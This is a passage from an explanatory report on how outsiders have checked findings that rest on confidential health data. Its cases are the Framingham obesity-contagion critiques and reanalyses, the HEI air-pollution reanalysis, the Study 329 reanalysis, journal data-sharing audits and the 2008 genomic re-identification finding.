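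The team could measure how much de-identification distorted the results only for analyses it had already done. It pointed out that nobody could predict the effect on an analysis that no one had thought of yet. Critics who reanalyze data often run analyses that nobody had planned for.

### More recent measurements from hospitals

In *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026) found that anonymisation can also make an association look stronger. They measured how well a patient's diagnosis explained the length of stay across 719,387 stays at University Hospital Mannheim between 2010 and 2024, then repeated the analysis on k-anonymous versions of the data with k set at 5, 10 and 15. Their software hid the diagnosis and length of stay for some patients, and replaced the other lengths of stay with averages for clusters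 of similar stays.

The software hid values for less than 3% of stays even at the strictest setting. The ranking of diagnoses by length of stay barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between the original and anonymised results. But the share of variation that diagnosis seemed to explain rose from 29% to 83% at k = 5, because averaging had removed most of the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. Diagnosis therefore appeared to explain most of the variation that remained. About 7% of diagnoses changed sign, for example from longer stays than average to shorter ones. The software's measure of information loss did not reflect these distortions.

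Kamdje Wabo and colleagues designed the test as a worst case by letting the software alter length of stay, the outcome they were studying. The listed changes to the Framingham data do not include altering anyone's weight, so this kind of distortion should not have affected the obesity results. The Mannheim result still shows that the number of missing records can be a poor guide to how badly the results are damaged.

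Pilgram, Meurers and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Anonymization*, got much better results with a study closer in size to Framingham. They used records of 5,217 German patients with chronic kidney disease, 98% of whom had a unique combination of six identifying facts, such as age, sex, height and weight. They made 200 anonymised versions of the data and recalculated a set of published results on each. On average, the new confidence intervals overlapped the original ones by more than 90%.

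That average somewhat overstates how well the results were preserved, because it includes analyses whose variables the anonymisation never touched. The results were also mostly simple percentages and averages, which tend to be easier to preserve than a regression on pairs of people. Across all the analyses, six estimates had intervals that did not overlap between the two datasets. One was the share of women without diabetes who had had a kidney biopsy. Its interval was 22.2% to 27.1% in one dataset and 29.7% to 34.5% in the other.

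Pilgram and colleagues also compared a general-purpose release with one designed around the published analyses. In the general-purpose version, they grouped height and weight into bands and dropped body-mass index. The index calculated from those bands was so imprecise that some patients could have been anything from normal weight to severely obese. In the tailored version, they dropped height and weight and kept the index in three bands (under 25, 25 to 29.9, and 30 or more). A researcher using Christakis and Fowler's obesity threshold of 30 could therefore still identify every obese patient whose index remained in the tailored version, but could not identify every obese patient in the general-purpose one.

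## Were outsiders able to check the Framingham findings?

Outsiders have tested the contagion findings in many ways, but nobody appears to have published the simplest check, which is to rerun the 2007 regression on the released file and see whether the result is still near 57%. The best-known criticisms used no Framingham records. They were based on close readings of the published papers, reasoning about what could be inferred from such data, or the same kind of regression run on a different survey. Studies using the restricted file came later and mostly addressed other questions.

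### Checks that needed only the published papers

In *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, the mathematician Russell Lyons (2010) examined the obesity, smoking, happiness and loneliness papers using their published estimates. He began with Christakis and Fowler's argument from the direction of friendship, which depends on the difference between two results. A person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% when a friend they had named became obese, but the change was not statistically significant when only the friend had named them.

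Lyons looked up the second estimate, which was 13%, with an interval that seems to run from −28% to 68%. That interval includes the first estimate, 57%, and the interval for the first estimate (6% to 123%) includes 13%. Christakis and Fowler had treated the second estimate as if it were zero, when it was only too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A rough calculation supports him. If the two estimates were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The same calculation gives Christakis and Fowler more support on mutual friends, since the gap between 171% and 13% would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But mutual friends are probably closer in every respect, including habits and surroundings, so that gap is weak evidence of influence.

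Comparing the two kinds of friendship properly requires fitting a single model that includes both, which requires the data. In the version of his paper dated May 2011, Lyons wrote that Christakis and Fowler had not made the network data available, which prevented "the most basic type of replication". The restricted file had been in dbGaP since 2009, so Lyons either did not know about it or did not think it counted as making the data available.

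Lyons next objected to the term for the friend's earlier obesity, which Christakis and Fowler had included to control for homophily. Its coefficient, b₃, was about as large as b₂, the coefficient on the friend's current obesity, but had the opposite sign. If the earlier term measured homophily, he argued, then homophily would affect the two friends in opposite ways. A more charitable reading treats the two terms together. When b₃ equals −b₂, they combine into b₂ × (change in the friend's obesity), which links the ego's weight to a friend who has just become obese but not to one who was obese all along. This reading is coherent, but it doesn't show that the earlier term removed the effect of homophily.

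Lyons also thought that an association that did not fade with distance pointed to homophily rather than influence. People who live hundreds of miles apart have fewer chances to influence each other, but they may have been alike when they became friends.

His most technical objection was that the model is circular. It uses Linda's obesity to predict Frank's at the same examination and, if Linda is also an ego, uses Frank's to predict Linda's. Ordinary logistic regression takes its predictors as given, but here each person's weight is supposed to depend partly on the other's.

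Tyler VanderWeele, Elizabeth Ogburn and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen offered a partial defence in *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests of No Contagion* (2012). If researchers take the friend's weight from one examination further back, the circularity disappears under the hypothesis that there is no contagion. They can then use the regression to test that hypothesis, even if the size of its estimate is unreliable. Christakis and Fowler had used earlier weights in a secondary analysis in 2007.

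Christakis and Fowler answered their critics at length in a statistics journal. They wrote that they did not consider their work the final word, and that the available methods had known limitations, many of them unavoidable. In *The analysis of social network data*, a commentary in the same issue, O'Malley (2012) compared their methods with the alternatives so that readers could judge. Christakis and Fowler have also shared their code, so critics can see exactly what they ran and test it on invented data where the right answer is known.

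The political scientists Hans Noel and Brendan Nyhan did such a check by simulating friendships and applying the Christakis–Fowler model to them (Nyhan 2011). They were concerned about "unfriending". If friends who grow less alike tend to stop being friends, the friendships that last will look as though the friends had kept each other similar. Their simulations suggested that this could bias the model's estimates.

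### Influence and the choice of similar friends

The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas made a more general argument in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). Suppose that some people love eating out, that they tend to befriend others who do, that the habit makes people gain weight over the years, and that nobody has recorded the habit. Someone who becomes obese probably loves eating out, so their friends probably do too, and are more likely to become obese. One friend's weight then predicts the other's even if neither influences the other. Controlling for earlier weight helps only to the extent that earlier weight reveals the habit.

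Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose half of all people have the habit, friends either both have it or both lack it, and the chance of becoming obese is 20% with the habit and 10% without it. An ego whose friend became obese then has a 16.7% chance of becoming obese, compared with 14.7% for other egos, an apparent increase of 13% without any contagion. If the chances are instead 30% and 5%, the apparent increase is 69%, which is more than the published figure for friends.

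Lifting the study's restrictions would not solve this problem, which they did not cause. Home coordinates would help rule out a shared restaurant as an explanation, but no version of FHS-Net records every habit that brings people together.

Christakis and several colleagues tried to get around the problem in *Estimating Peer Effects in Longitudinal Dyadic Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2014). They used genes associated with body weight to isolate a part of a friend's weight that shared surroundings, such as a restaurant, could not have caused. They found that one friend's weight had a positive effect on the other's. The method still relies on assumptions about how genes affect weight over time and who befriends whom, which the data cannot fully test.

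VanderWeele took a different approach in *Sensitivity Analysis for Contagion Effects in Social Networks* (2011), asking how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the published results. A standard formula for such questions is:

apparent risk ratio = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀)

Here g is the factor by which the trait multiplies a person's risk, p₁ is the share of egos with the trait among those whose friend became obese, and p₀ is the share among the other egos. The next table applies the formula to the 2007 estimates, using an invented trait that triples the risk of obesity (g = 3) and that 20% of the other egos have (p₀ = 0.2).

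| Who became obese | Published increase and interval | Share with the trait needed to explain the whole increase | Share needed to bring the interval's lower end to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend the ego had named | 57% (6% to 123%) | 60% | 24% |
| A mutual friend | 171% (59% to 326%) | impossible | 61% |
| A sibling | 40% (21% to 60%) | 48% | 35% |
| A spouse | 37% (7% to 73%) | 46% | 25% |

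Even if every person with an obese mutual friend had the trait, the trait could not produce a 171% increase. The headline result for friends is harder to judge, because only a large imbalance in the trait could explain all of it, but a small one, 24% against 20%, would make it statistically insignificant.

VanderWeele concluded that the findings on obesity and smoking were reasonably robust to hidden traits of this kind, and those on happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. This was the most favourable result of any outside check. It depends on a judgement about which hidden traits are plausible, and a reader who thinks that friends have a great deal in common can reasonably disagree with it.

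### The same method applied to acne and height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, who used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health) in their replication of the obesity result, also used it for a kind of placebo test. In *Detecting Implausible Social Network Effects in Acne, Height, and Headaches* (2008), they applied the usual regression to traits that friends can hardly pass to each other. Each sample had between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents who had named a friend in the survey.

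The regression showed apparent contagion in acne, headaches and height. Having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with an extra fifth of an inch in the adolescent's own height. Only the height result was statistically significant. When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher controlled for shared surroundings, all three estimates shrank, and the height estimate was no longer significant.

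According to Lyons, Christakis and Fowler replied that the pair had found only insignificant results, and they also ran a simulation. The first point is fair for acne and headaches but not for height, where the interval before the extra controls ran from 15% to 26%. VanderWeele's analysis gives Christakis and Fowler a better reply. He found that a fairly weak hidden trait would explain the results for acne, height and headaches, while obesity would need a stronger one. The placebo test shows that the method can find contagion where there is none, but data on acne cannot show how much of the 57% is an error of the same kind.

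Christakis and Fowler's broadest defence is that others have found the same result in other data. By 2008 three teams had found an association between friends' weights in Add Health, a survey of American teenagers, though they disagreed about what it meant. Christakis and Fowler then analysed the survey themselves and reported that the peer effect remained. This is good evidence that the Framingham association was not a coding error or peculiar to one Massachusetts town. It is much weaker evidence that friends influence each other's weight, because teenagers also choose friends like themselves, which would bias both datasets in the same way.

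### What outsiders did with the Framingham records

A study of drinking illustrates what the released data can support. *Alcohol consumption as a socially contagious phenomenon in the Framingham Heart Study* (Van den Ende, van der Maas and colleagues, 2024) combined the network with participants' reports of how much they drank between 1971 and 2001. The researchers, working in Amsterdam, obtained the data under dbGaP's standard agreement and had access to every consent group. The first wave had 7,219 people with known drinking habits and the last had 2,904.

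They sorted people into abstainers, moderate drinkers and heavy drinkers, defining heavy drinking as more than seven drinks a week for women and more than fourteen for men. They then used a model from the study of infectious disease. In each period, a person can change category either spontaneously, at a fixed rate, or in response to contacts in another category, at a rate that rises with the number of those contacts. Each heavy-drinking contact raised a moderate drinker's probability of becoming a heavy drinker by 40%. Each abstaining contact raised the probability of giving up drinking by 18%.

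The direction agrees with an earlier finding from Christakis and Fowler's own group, cited in *Societal spirits in the silver streak* (van den Ende, Freichel and colleagues, 2025), that people connected to heavy drinkers were 50% more likely to drink heavily. But the infection model treats any association with a person's contacts as influence, so it cannot separate influence from homophily. The 2025 paper found that a person's drinking predicted later changes in their contacts' drinking, and vice versa. This could mean that people influence each other, or that people who drink more change whom they spend time with.

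The network was also sparse, with an average of 0.7 friends per person, so the researchers treated every friendship as mutual. This discarded the information on direction that the 2007 argument had relied on. Most of the contacts in their model were relatives. However, they could use the file to examine people who had dropped out. In the 2025 study, dropouts were similar to the people who stayed in drinking and number of contacts, but they smoked 45% more. Outsiders can measure this loss because the file still contains the dropouts' early records, unlike those of people the Framingham study removed before release.

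#### Are the participants independent?

Standard regression assumes that people's outcomes are independent, apart from what the model accounts for. If every participant had an identical twin in the sample who always weighed the same, 2,000 records would contain only as much information as 1,000, and the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the reported one. The Framingham sample includes many relatives, spouses and neighbours, so its reported standard errors are probably also too small, though by less than in this example.

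Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, used the released records to test whether participants with social ties had similar outcomes. They adapted Moran's I, a statistic geographers use to tell whether nearby places resemble each other. For each pair of people with a tie, they calculated how far each person's outcome was above or below the average and multiplied the two numbers. They then averaged these products over all the ties and divided by the variance. The products tend to be positive if people with ties resemble each other. To see how large a value chance could produce, they shuffled the outcomes among the participants many times while keeping the ties fixed.

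They refitted a secondary version of the 2007 obesity model for siblings at the third examination, using one sibling per person. Obesity at that examination was 7.1 standard deviations more clustered than expected under independence, and siblings' obesity at the previous examination was 15.9 standard deviations more clustered. The regression residuals were still clustered, by 2.8 standard deviations. All three results were significant at the 1% level.

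The clustering of siblings' weights is evidence that the published intervals are too narrow. It is not evidence against contagion, because siblings' weights would also cluster if obesity were contagious. Lee and Ogburn also warn that two unrelated traits can appear to be associated in a single network because both cluster along the same ties. In one set of simulations, fewer than 70% of nominal 95% intervals contained the true value when dependence was strong.

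This check suits a restricted file unusually well because missing ties do not generally invalidate a positive result, though they make the test less likely to detect dependence. Lee and Ogburn could therefore draw a conclusion without the missing quarter of the cases.

They also tested papers unrelated to contagion, picking the first five they found whose models they could refit with the released variables. One linked obesity to a heavier left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects* re-examined this link in October 2026, again using files from dbGaP and without collaboration from Framingham's investigators. It compared 371 obese participants with 1,976 others. An ordinary matched analysis gave a p-value of about one in 100 million. When the paper matched only people more than three ties apart and allowed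 for the greatest dependence its method permits, the p-value could be as high as 0.625 in the worst case. The result remains significant if dependence is weak.

#### Two reanalyses that found no clear contagion

*Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis* (2020) analyzed 4,849 Framingham pairs of friends, spouses and siblings. Before any correction for homophily, having a friend, spouse or sibling who was obese at the first examination was associated with a body-mass index 0.24 points higher at the next one (standard error 0.10).

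The paper then used a negative control, a variable that should have no effect on the outcome and can therefore reveal bias. It chose the alter's weight at the later examination, on the grounds that this cannot affect the ego's weight at that same time. The results suggested that homophily was present, and no contagion effect remained statistically significant after the correction. If friends influenced each other between examinations, the corrected estimates could be wrong, but the method would still give a valid test of whether there was any contagion. Lyons's warning applies to critics too, since an estimate that is no longer significant is not necessarily zero. The data may also have come through an insider. The authors thank O'Malley, who has worked with Christakis on these records, for "tremendous help on the data analysis section".

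The most direct challenge came from Ogburn, Sofrygin and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Inference for Social Network Data*. In a version dated February 2020, they analysed 3,766 people at the first two examinations as one connected network instead of separate pairs. Ogburn gives the results in the slides *Social network dependence and the replication crisis*. The estimated effect of adding one obese contact to everybody's network was a zero change in the probability of obesity (interval −1 to +1 percentage points). The estimated effect of raising the average body-mass index of people's friends by half a standard deviation was a 0.25-point increase in their own (interval −0.47 to 0.98).

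The obesity estimate is precise enough to exclude a large effect. If 5% of people became obese between two examinations, a 57% increase would add almost 3 percentage points, well outside the interval. The BMI estimate is much less precise and does not exclude a moderate effect. Ogburn and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with the 2007 results because they changed both the model and the measure of influence.

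Their method also assumes that the network is complete and accurate, since a missing tie makes the measure of someone's exposure to obese friends wrong. The Framingham network lacks most of the friends whom participants named. The method further assumes that obesity could have spread only to direct contacts in the time between the two measurements. Judging by the midpoints that van den Ende and colleagues list, the first two waves were about nine years apart, long enough for weight gain to pass through several people. So the null result counts against contagion, but less strongly than its narrow interval suggests.

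### Why there is no published reproduction

Lee and Ogburn came closest to reproducing the 2007 paper from the dbGaP data, but the main text of their article reports how clustered the outcomes were and does not compare their regression estimate with the published one. They also used the 2007 paper's secondary model instead of its main one because, following Lyons, they thought the main one was misspecified.

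This may explain much of the gap, because statisticians who had decided that the regression was the wrong one had little reason to spend months on an application to rerun it. A mismatch would also have been hard to interpret without figures from the authors' own re-run. Outsiders could use the file to fit new models, run tests of independence and study other behaviours. But it did not contain the same people, dates and locations, so even a perfect reproduction attempt might not have returned 57%. As a result, nobody independent of the authors appears to have confirmed in print that the original data and code produce the original numbers.

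### Which checks changed people's minds

The checks that needed no Framingham records had the most influence. A 2022 review, *Analytic Advances in Social Networks and Health in the Twenty-First Century*, calls the Framingham work arguably the most influential on networks and health since 2000. It adds that the field's move towards studying contagion in general "necessitated a deep discussion of causal identification", meaning how to tell influence from other causes of similar patterns. Shalizi and Thomas's argument and the acne study are both part of that discussion. Ogburn and colleagues cite Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, Lyons, and Shalizi and Thomas in explaining why network research needs new methods.

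Researchers in other fields seem to have picked up a simplified version of the criticism. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns*, also from 2022, says that Christakis and Fowler had no way to control for environmental causes, and that Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found that such causes could entirely explain the contagion of weight gain. This goes too far, because Cohen-Cole and Fletcher studied adolescents in another survey, and Christakis and Fowler did have indirect tests for shared surroundings, though these were weaker than the two had claimed.

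By the time analyses of the Framingham records appeared, many statisticians had already lost confidence that the 57% figure measured influence, for reasons anyone could follow without applying for the data. Ogburn and colleagues reported their null result in 2020, more than twelve years after the obesity paper, and reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2024. Their work gave sceptics an estimate close to zero from Framingham itself, which theory could not provide. The association between friends' weights has held up much better, mainly because other teams found it in Add Health.

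## Which other ways of opening confidential data have let outsiders check results?

Nobody appears to have reproduced the obesity result from Framingham's restricted file, but outsiders have reproduced other findings that rest on confidential health records, under quite different arrangements. An independent institute chose a team to examine the complete records of two air pollution studies. A drug company let its critics read patients' records through a locked computer system. Two medical journals made authors promise to send their data to people who asked.

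### Air pollution: a trusted third party with all the data

In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities Study linked polluted air to early death. Its researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the risk of dying was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later another team used American Cancer Society (ACS) records of 552,138 adults and reported a 17% difference. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies to set a new limit on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

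Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted to see the data. Some argued that the public should have access to anything federal money had paid for. Others replied that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

Harvard responded by asking a third party, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), to organise an independent check, and the American Cancer Society later joined in. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how this worked. HEI typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so it has reason to keep the trust of both regulators and industry.

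Harvard and the ACS did not choose who would examine their work. HEI's board appointed a nine-member expert panel and excluded anyone affiliated with either study. It did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position, and the panel included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published doubts about the evidence. The panel then invited research teams to apply, and 13 did. After checking for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or advocacy about the new limit, it recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An outside evaluator working inside an AI company might see as much as Krewski's team did, but would be less independent if the company had picked the evaluator.

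Everyone involved signed an agreement in March 1998. Krewski's team had to keep the original data in a secure computing facility and return or destroy it at the end. Neither the team nor HEI could share the data without the original researchers' written consent. The original researchers supplied documents, answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

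#### The audit

Someone who reruns an analysis on a cleaned data file can't detect mistakes that the researchers made in preparing the file. So auditors first compared each study's file with the underlying records, using random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. Auditors can miss some mistakes this way, but if they find no errors in 250 randomly chosen records, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of all the records contain one.

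In the Six Cities data, the auditors found a programming error that had ended some participants' follow-up too early. The error removed only about 1% of the total observation time, but the loss was greatest in Portage and Topeka, two of the less polluted cities, and Watertown lost none. An uneven loss like this can bias a comparison between cities, and readers of the published paper could not have detected it. In the ACS data, programming errors had left out 5,421 deaths among women, almost a tenth of all the deaths. The ACS had noticed these errors before the audit.

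The errors turned out to matter very little.

| | Six Cities Study | ACS study |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Gap in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities | 18.6 µg/m³ | 24.5 µg/m³ |
| Published increase in the risk of death across that gap | 26% | 17% |
| Increase according to Krewski's team | 28% | 18% |

Even full access had limits, because some records no longer existed. The ACS had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them, and the auditors had no raw pollution measurements for that study. Krewski's team built a new pollution dataset from historical measurements and got essentially the same results.

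The original pollution database for the Six Cities Study was gone, and the auditors found no written account of which readings the researchers had excluded. They worked out from the surviving files that the exclusion rules had changed from one year to another. When they applied one of the rules to every year, the average fine-particle level stayed much the same in most cities but changed by 15% in Topeka.

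#### What the reanalysis added

Krewski's team then tried other ways of analysing the data. Adding information that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as marital status and physical activity, did not materially change the findings. The association between fine particles and death weakened when the team accounted for the fact that nearby cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates. It also weakened when they included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible.

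The reanalysis therefore tested the critics' objections as well as confirming that the original arithmetic was sound. But it took a lot of time and labour. The report lists 31 people on the reanalysis team, and it came out more than three years after Harvard's request.

#### The dispute over "secret science"

The reanalysis did not settle whether a regulator should rely on data that the public can't see. The Six Cities Study faced aggressive scrutiny from Congress and the EPA on the grounds that it used "secret science" (Harvard Magazine, 2018). In 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public. It adopted a softer version that gave such studies less weight in January 2021, and a federal court vacated it the following month.

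Supporters of such rules have a point, because people who pay for costly pollution limits can reasonably ask to see the evidence. HEI's reanalysis also answered only the questions that one panel thought important in the late 1990s, and a critic with a new idea twenty years later would need the original researchers' permission to test it. But a rule that counts only public data would penalise almost any study based on private medical records, even one that an independent team had audited and reproduced. For the narrower task of checking the original numbers, HEI's work is about as good a substitute for public access as one could hope for.

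### Study 329: a locked remote system

In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. Their evidence was Study 329, which randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. Paroxetine's maker, SmithKline Beecham, paid for the trial and later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* (2016) recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine's use in children.

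In 2013 an international group of researchers called on companies to correct misreported trials, and encouraged independent teams to do it if the companies would not. GSK stood by the 2001 paper, so a team took on Study 329. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, drew on three sets of material:

- **The company's own report on the trial.** GSK had already put this on its public website, with most of its appendices.
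- **Data on individual participants.** The team could analyse these only through GSK's online portal, and only after GSK had approved its analysis plan.
- **The case report forms.** These are the forms on which the trial's doctors recorded what happened to each patient. After some negotiation, GSK put all 275 patients' forms, about 77,000 pages, on the portal.

#### Working through the "periscope"

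The portal was a remote desktop that ran in a single window. Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data from drug* that they could not use outside software with it and had to enter several passwords repeatedly. Their team, which nicknamed the portal the periscope, could see only one page of the forms at a time and could not print or annotate pages. GSK's chief medical officer, Shannon (2014), replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of drug trial* that the company had built the system to help researchers and that he was sorry the team had found it difficult.

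In practice, only one person could do the reading, with a second helping on ambiguous cases. They spent about a thousand hours on 93 of the 275 patients (34%). If those patients' forms were of average length, they read about 26 pages an hour, and reading every patient's forms would have taken about 3,000 hours. A locked system can therefore give outsiders access to every record and still prevent them from checking most of the records.

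The 93 patients whose forms the team read were 85 who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others who were known to have become suicidal. This was a sensible way to look for serious harm when time was short. But unlike HEI's samples, this one wasn't random, so it can't show how common recording errors were among the other 182 patients.

#### How the conclusions changed

The reanalysis concluded that neither drug worked better than the placebo and that both caused more harm. The next table compares some of the numbers.

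| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score (reanalysis) | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Adverse events, 2001 paper | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Adverse events, company report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Adverse events, reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, company report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

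Scores fell by 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on the placebo, and the difference was not statistically significant. The plan written before the trial began, called the protocol, had set four points as a meaningful difference. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their efficacy figures and those in the company's report. They reached a different conclusion from the 2001 paper because they used only the outcomes in the protocol. The paper's significant results came from four outcomes that the protocol did not mention. According to the company's report, those four were in an analysis plan written before the trial was unblinded. The team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

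The figures on harm depended more on how people classified the events. The company had coded suicidal behaviour mostly as "emotional lability". The 2001 paper also left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and it grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in all three groups. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Their totals are not fully comparable with the earlier ones because the team also counted events while patients were coming off the drugs. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other coding decisions would give different figures.

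A patient reader could have made most of these corrections without the locked portal, using documents that GSK had already published. The reanalysis figures in the table for adverse events and suicidal behaviour come from the company's public report, and Le Noury and colleagues say that they needed only the company's report for efficacy. The case report forms did add new information, since they recorded 159 adverse events for the paroxetine patients whom the team checked, compared with 136 in the company's listing.

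The team was also less neutral than HEI's. One member had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and another had done paid work on Study 329 for a law firm suing the company. HEI's panel would probably have turned them down. But committed critics are the people most likely to spend a thousand hours reading forms, and an arrangement that admits only neutral people may shut them out. Readers can check for bias here because the team published its data tables and code.

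Few people have used such systems to check published results. By November 2019, three large platforms offered data from about 8,000 trials. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, found 88 publications from these platforms, only three of which were reanalyses. One was the work on Study 329, another suggested that the original trial had overestimated a treatment's benefit, and the third agreed with the original. Low use remains a problem, and many available datasets receive no requests, according to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (2026).

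### Sharing on request under journal rules

A journal can require authors to share their data as a condition of publication. This takes little effort from the journal, but it leaves the authors to do the work after they already have the publication they wanted.

In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues tested how well journals' data-sharing requirements work. They sought data from all 37 eligible trials submitted to *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* after those journals began to require sharing. They followed the instructions in each paper, and when the instructions said to email the authors, they sent up to four messages.

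They had decided beforehand that effective policies should produce data from at least 80% of trials. They got usable data for 17 of the 37, or 46%. When authors sent anything, the median wait was four days. Of the others, seven never answered, two agreed and then stopped answering, and six refused. One research team, behind two of the trials, wanted £607 to prepare the data. None of the authors who withheld data gave privacy as the reason.

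Naudet and colleagues then repeated the main analyses and fully reproduced the results of 14 of the 17 trials (82%). In two more they found small discrepancies that did not affect the conclusions. The remaining paper did not describe its methods clearly enough for anyone to repeat them.

The 82% applies only to the 17 trials whose authors shared their data. Naudet and colleagues point out that authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share. The true figure for all 37 trials could be anywhere from 38% (14 of 37), if none of the 20 missing trials were reproducible, to 92% (34 of 37), if all of them were. These worst-case bounds are wide because more than half the trials are missing, and repeating the 17 analyses more carefully would not narrow them much.

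Siebert and colleagues ran a similar test on trials with higher stakes. They randomly selected 62 of the 292 main studies behind new medicines that the European Union approved between 2017 and 2019, and asked the sponsors for the data. They received data for ten of the 62 (16%) after a median wait of 253 days, though legal review on the researchers' own side caused some of the delay.

Their method of checking was stricter than Naudet's. The researcher reanalysed each trial from the protocol and the data without seeing the published results, so he could not steer towards them. The conclusions held up in all ten trials. That is good evidence about those ten, but the share that would hold up in the full sample could be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

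Both teams mostly tested each trial's main outcome, and Naudet's team used data that the authors had already cleaned and coded. In Study 329, the problems with the safety data arose earlier, when staff copied events from the forms and categorized them. A check that starts from the cleaned file would miss such errors, which is why HEI's auditors began with questionnaires and death certificates.

Requests succeed more often when the data are already in a repository. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* (2025) describes a team that requested 86 trial datasets from repositories and obtained 76, or 88%. The team asked only for datasets that someone had already chosen to list, so this doesn't mean that using a repository would make the same authors twice as cooperative. But a repository can still handle requests after an author has changed jobs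 or lost interest. It can also refuse them, and in five cases the reviewers did not accept the team's proposal as a valid reason for sharing.

Authors who prepare their own files may also overlook private details. Three of the datasets that Naudet and colleagues received included birthdates, and one of those also included postcodes.

### Why custodians are strict

In 2008 geneticists discovered that some genetic data previously considered safe to publish was not. Many genetic studies compare people who have a disease with people who do not, at hundreds of thousands of points in the genome where people commonly differ, called SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms). A study can report how common a variant is in each group without publishing any individual's DNA. NIH had put these pooled figures on open web pages, including the public part of dbGaP.

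Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a particular person is in the pool. For each SNP they calculated:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the share of the person's own two copies that carry the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), M is the variant's share in the pool, and P is its share in a reference population of similar ancestry. D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. For someone outside the pool, positive and negative values should roughly cancel out over many SNPs. For someone in it, the average should be slightly above zero, because that person's DNA has pulled the pool's figures towards their own. The test statistic compares this average with its standard error:

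T = (average of D) / (standard deviation of D / √number of SNPs)

The method works by adding up many tiny shifts. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 people and, at every SNP, 30% of the copies in the reference population carry the variant. A person with two copies raises the pool's share at that SNP from 30% to 30.07%. Random differences between groups of 1,000 people are about 1 percentage point, so this shift is undetectable at a single SNP. Averaged over all their SNPs, the person's presence raises D by about 0.03 points. With 500,000 independent SNPs, the random error in the average shrinks by a factor of about 700, to 0.0015 points, so the shift is about 20 times the error. Real SNPs are not all independent, so the true margin is smaller, but it is still more than enough to detect the person.

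Homer and colleagues confirmed the method on laboratory mixtures, including some in which a person contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. They noted that pooled figures therefore do not hide who took part in a study.

To use the method, an attacker must already have a detailed genetic profile of the person. The attacker could then learn whether that person was in the study and in which group, which could reveal that the person has the disease. NIH warned that an attacker might also be able to infer whether a relative was in one of the groups.

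NIH removed the pooled files from open access on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out (NIH, 2008). After that, researchers had to apply for them. The Scientist reported in *NIH reins in genome access* that the Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute withdrew similar data. Elizabeth Nabel, who helped lead NIH's oversight of such data, thought it unlikely that anyone's privacy had been violated, but said, "We wanted to err on the side of caution" (reproduced in Open Access News, 2008).

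The withdrawal made checking harder because readers now needed an approved application to see the pooled results. Journals had required geneticists to release these results partly so that others could judge the quality of the data. In 2018, NIH decided that it had been too cautious and restored public access to the pooled results of most studies, keeping controls on the sensitive ones.

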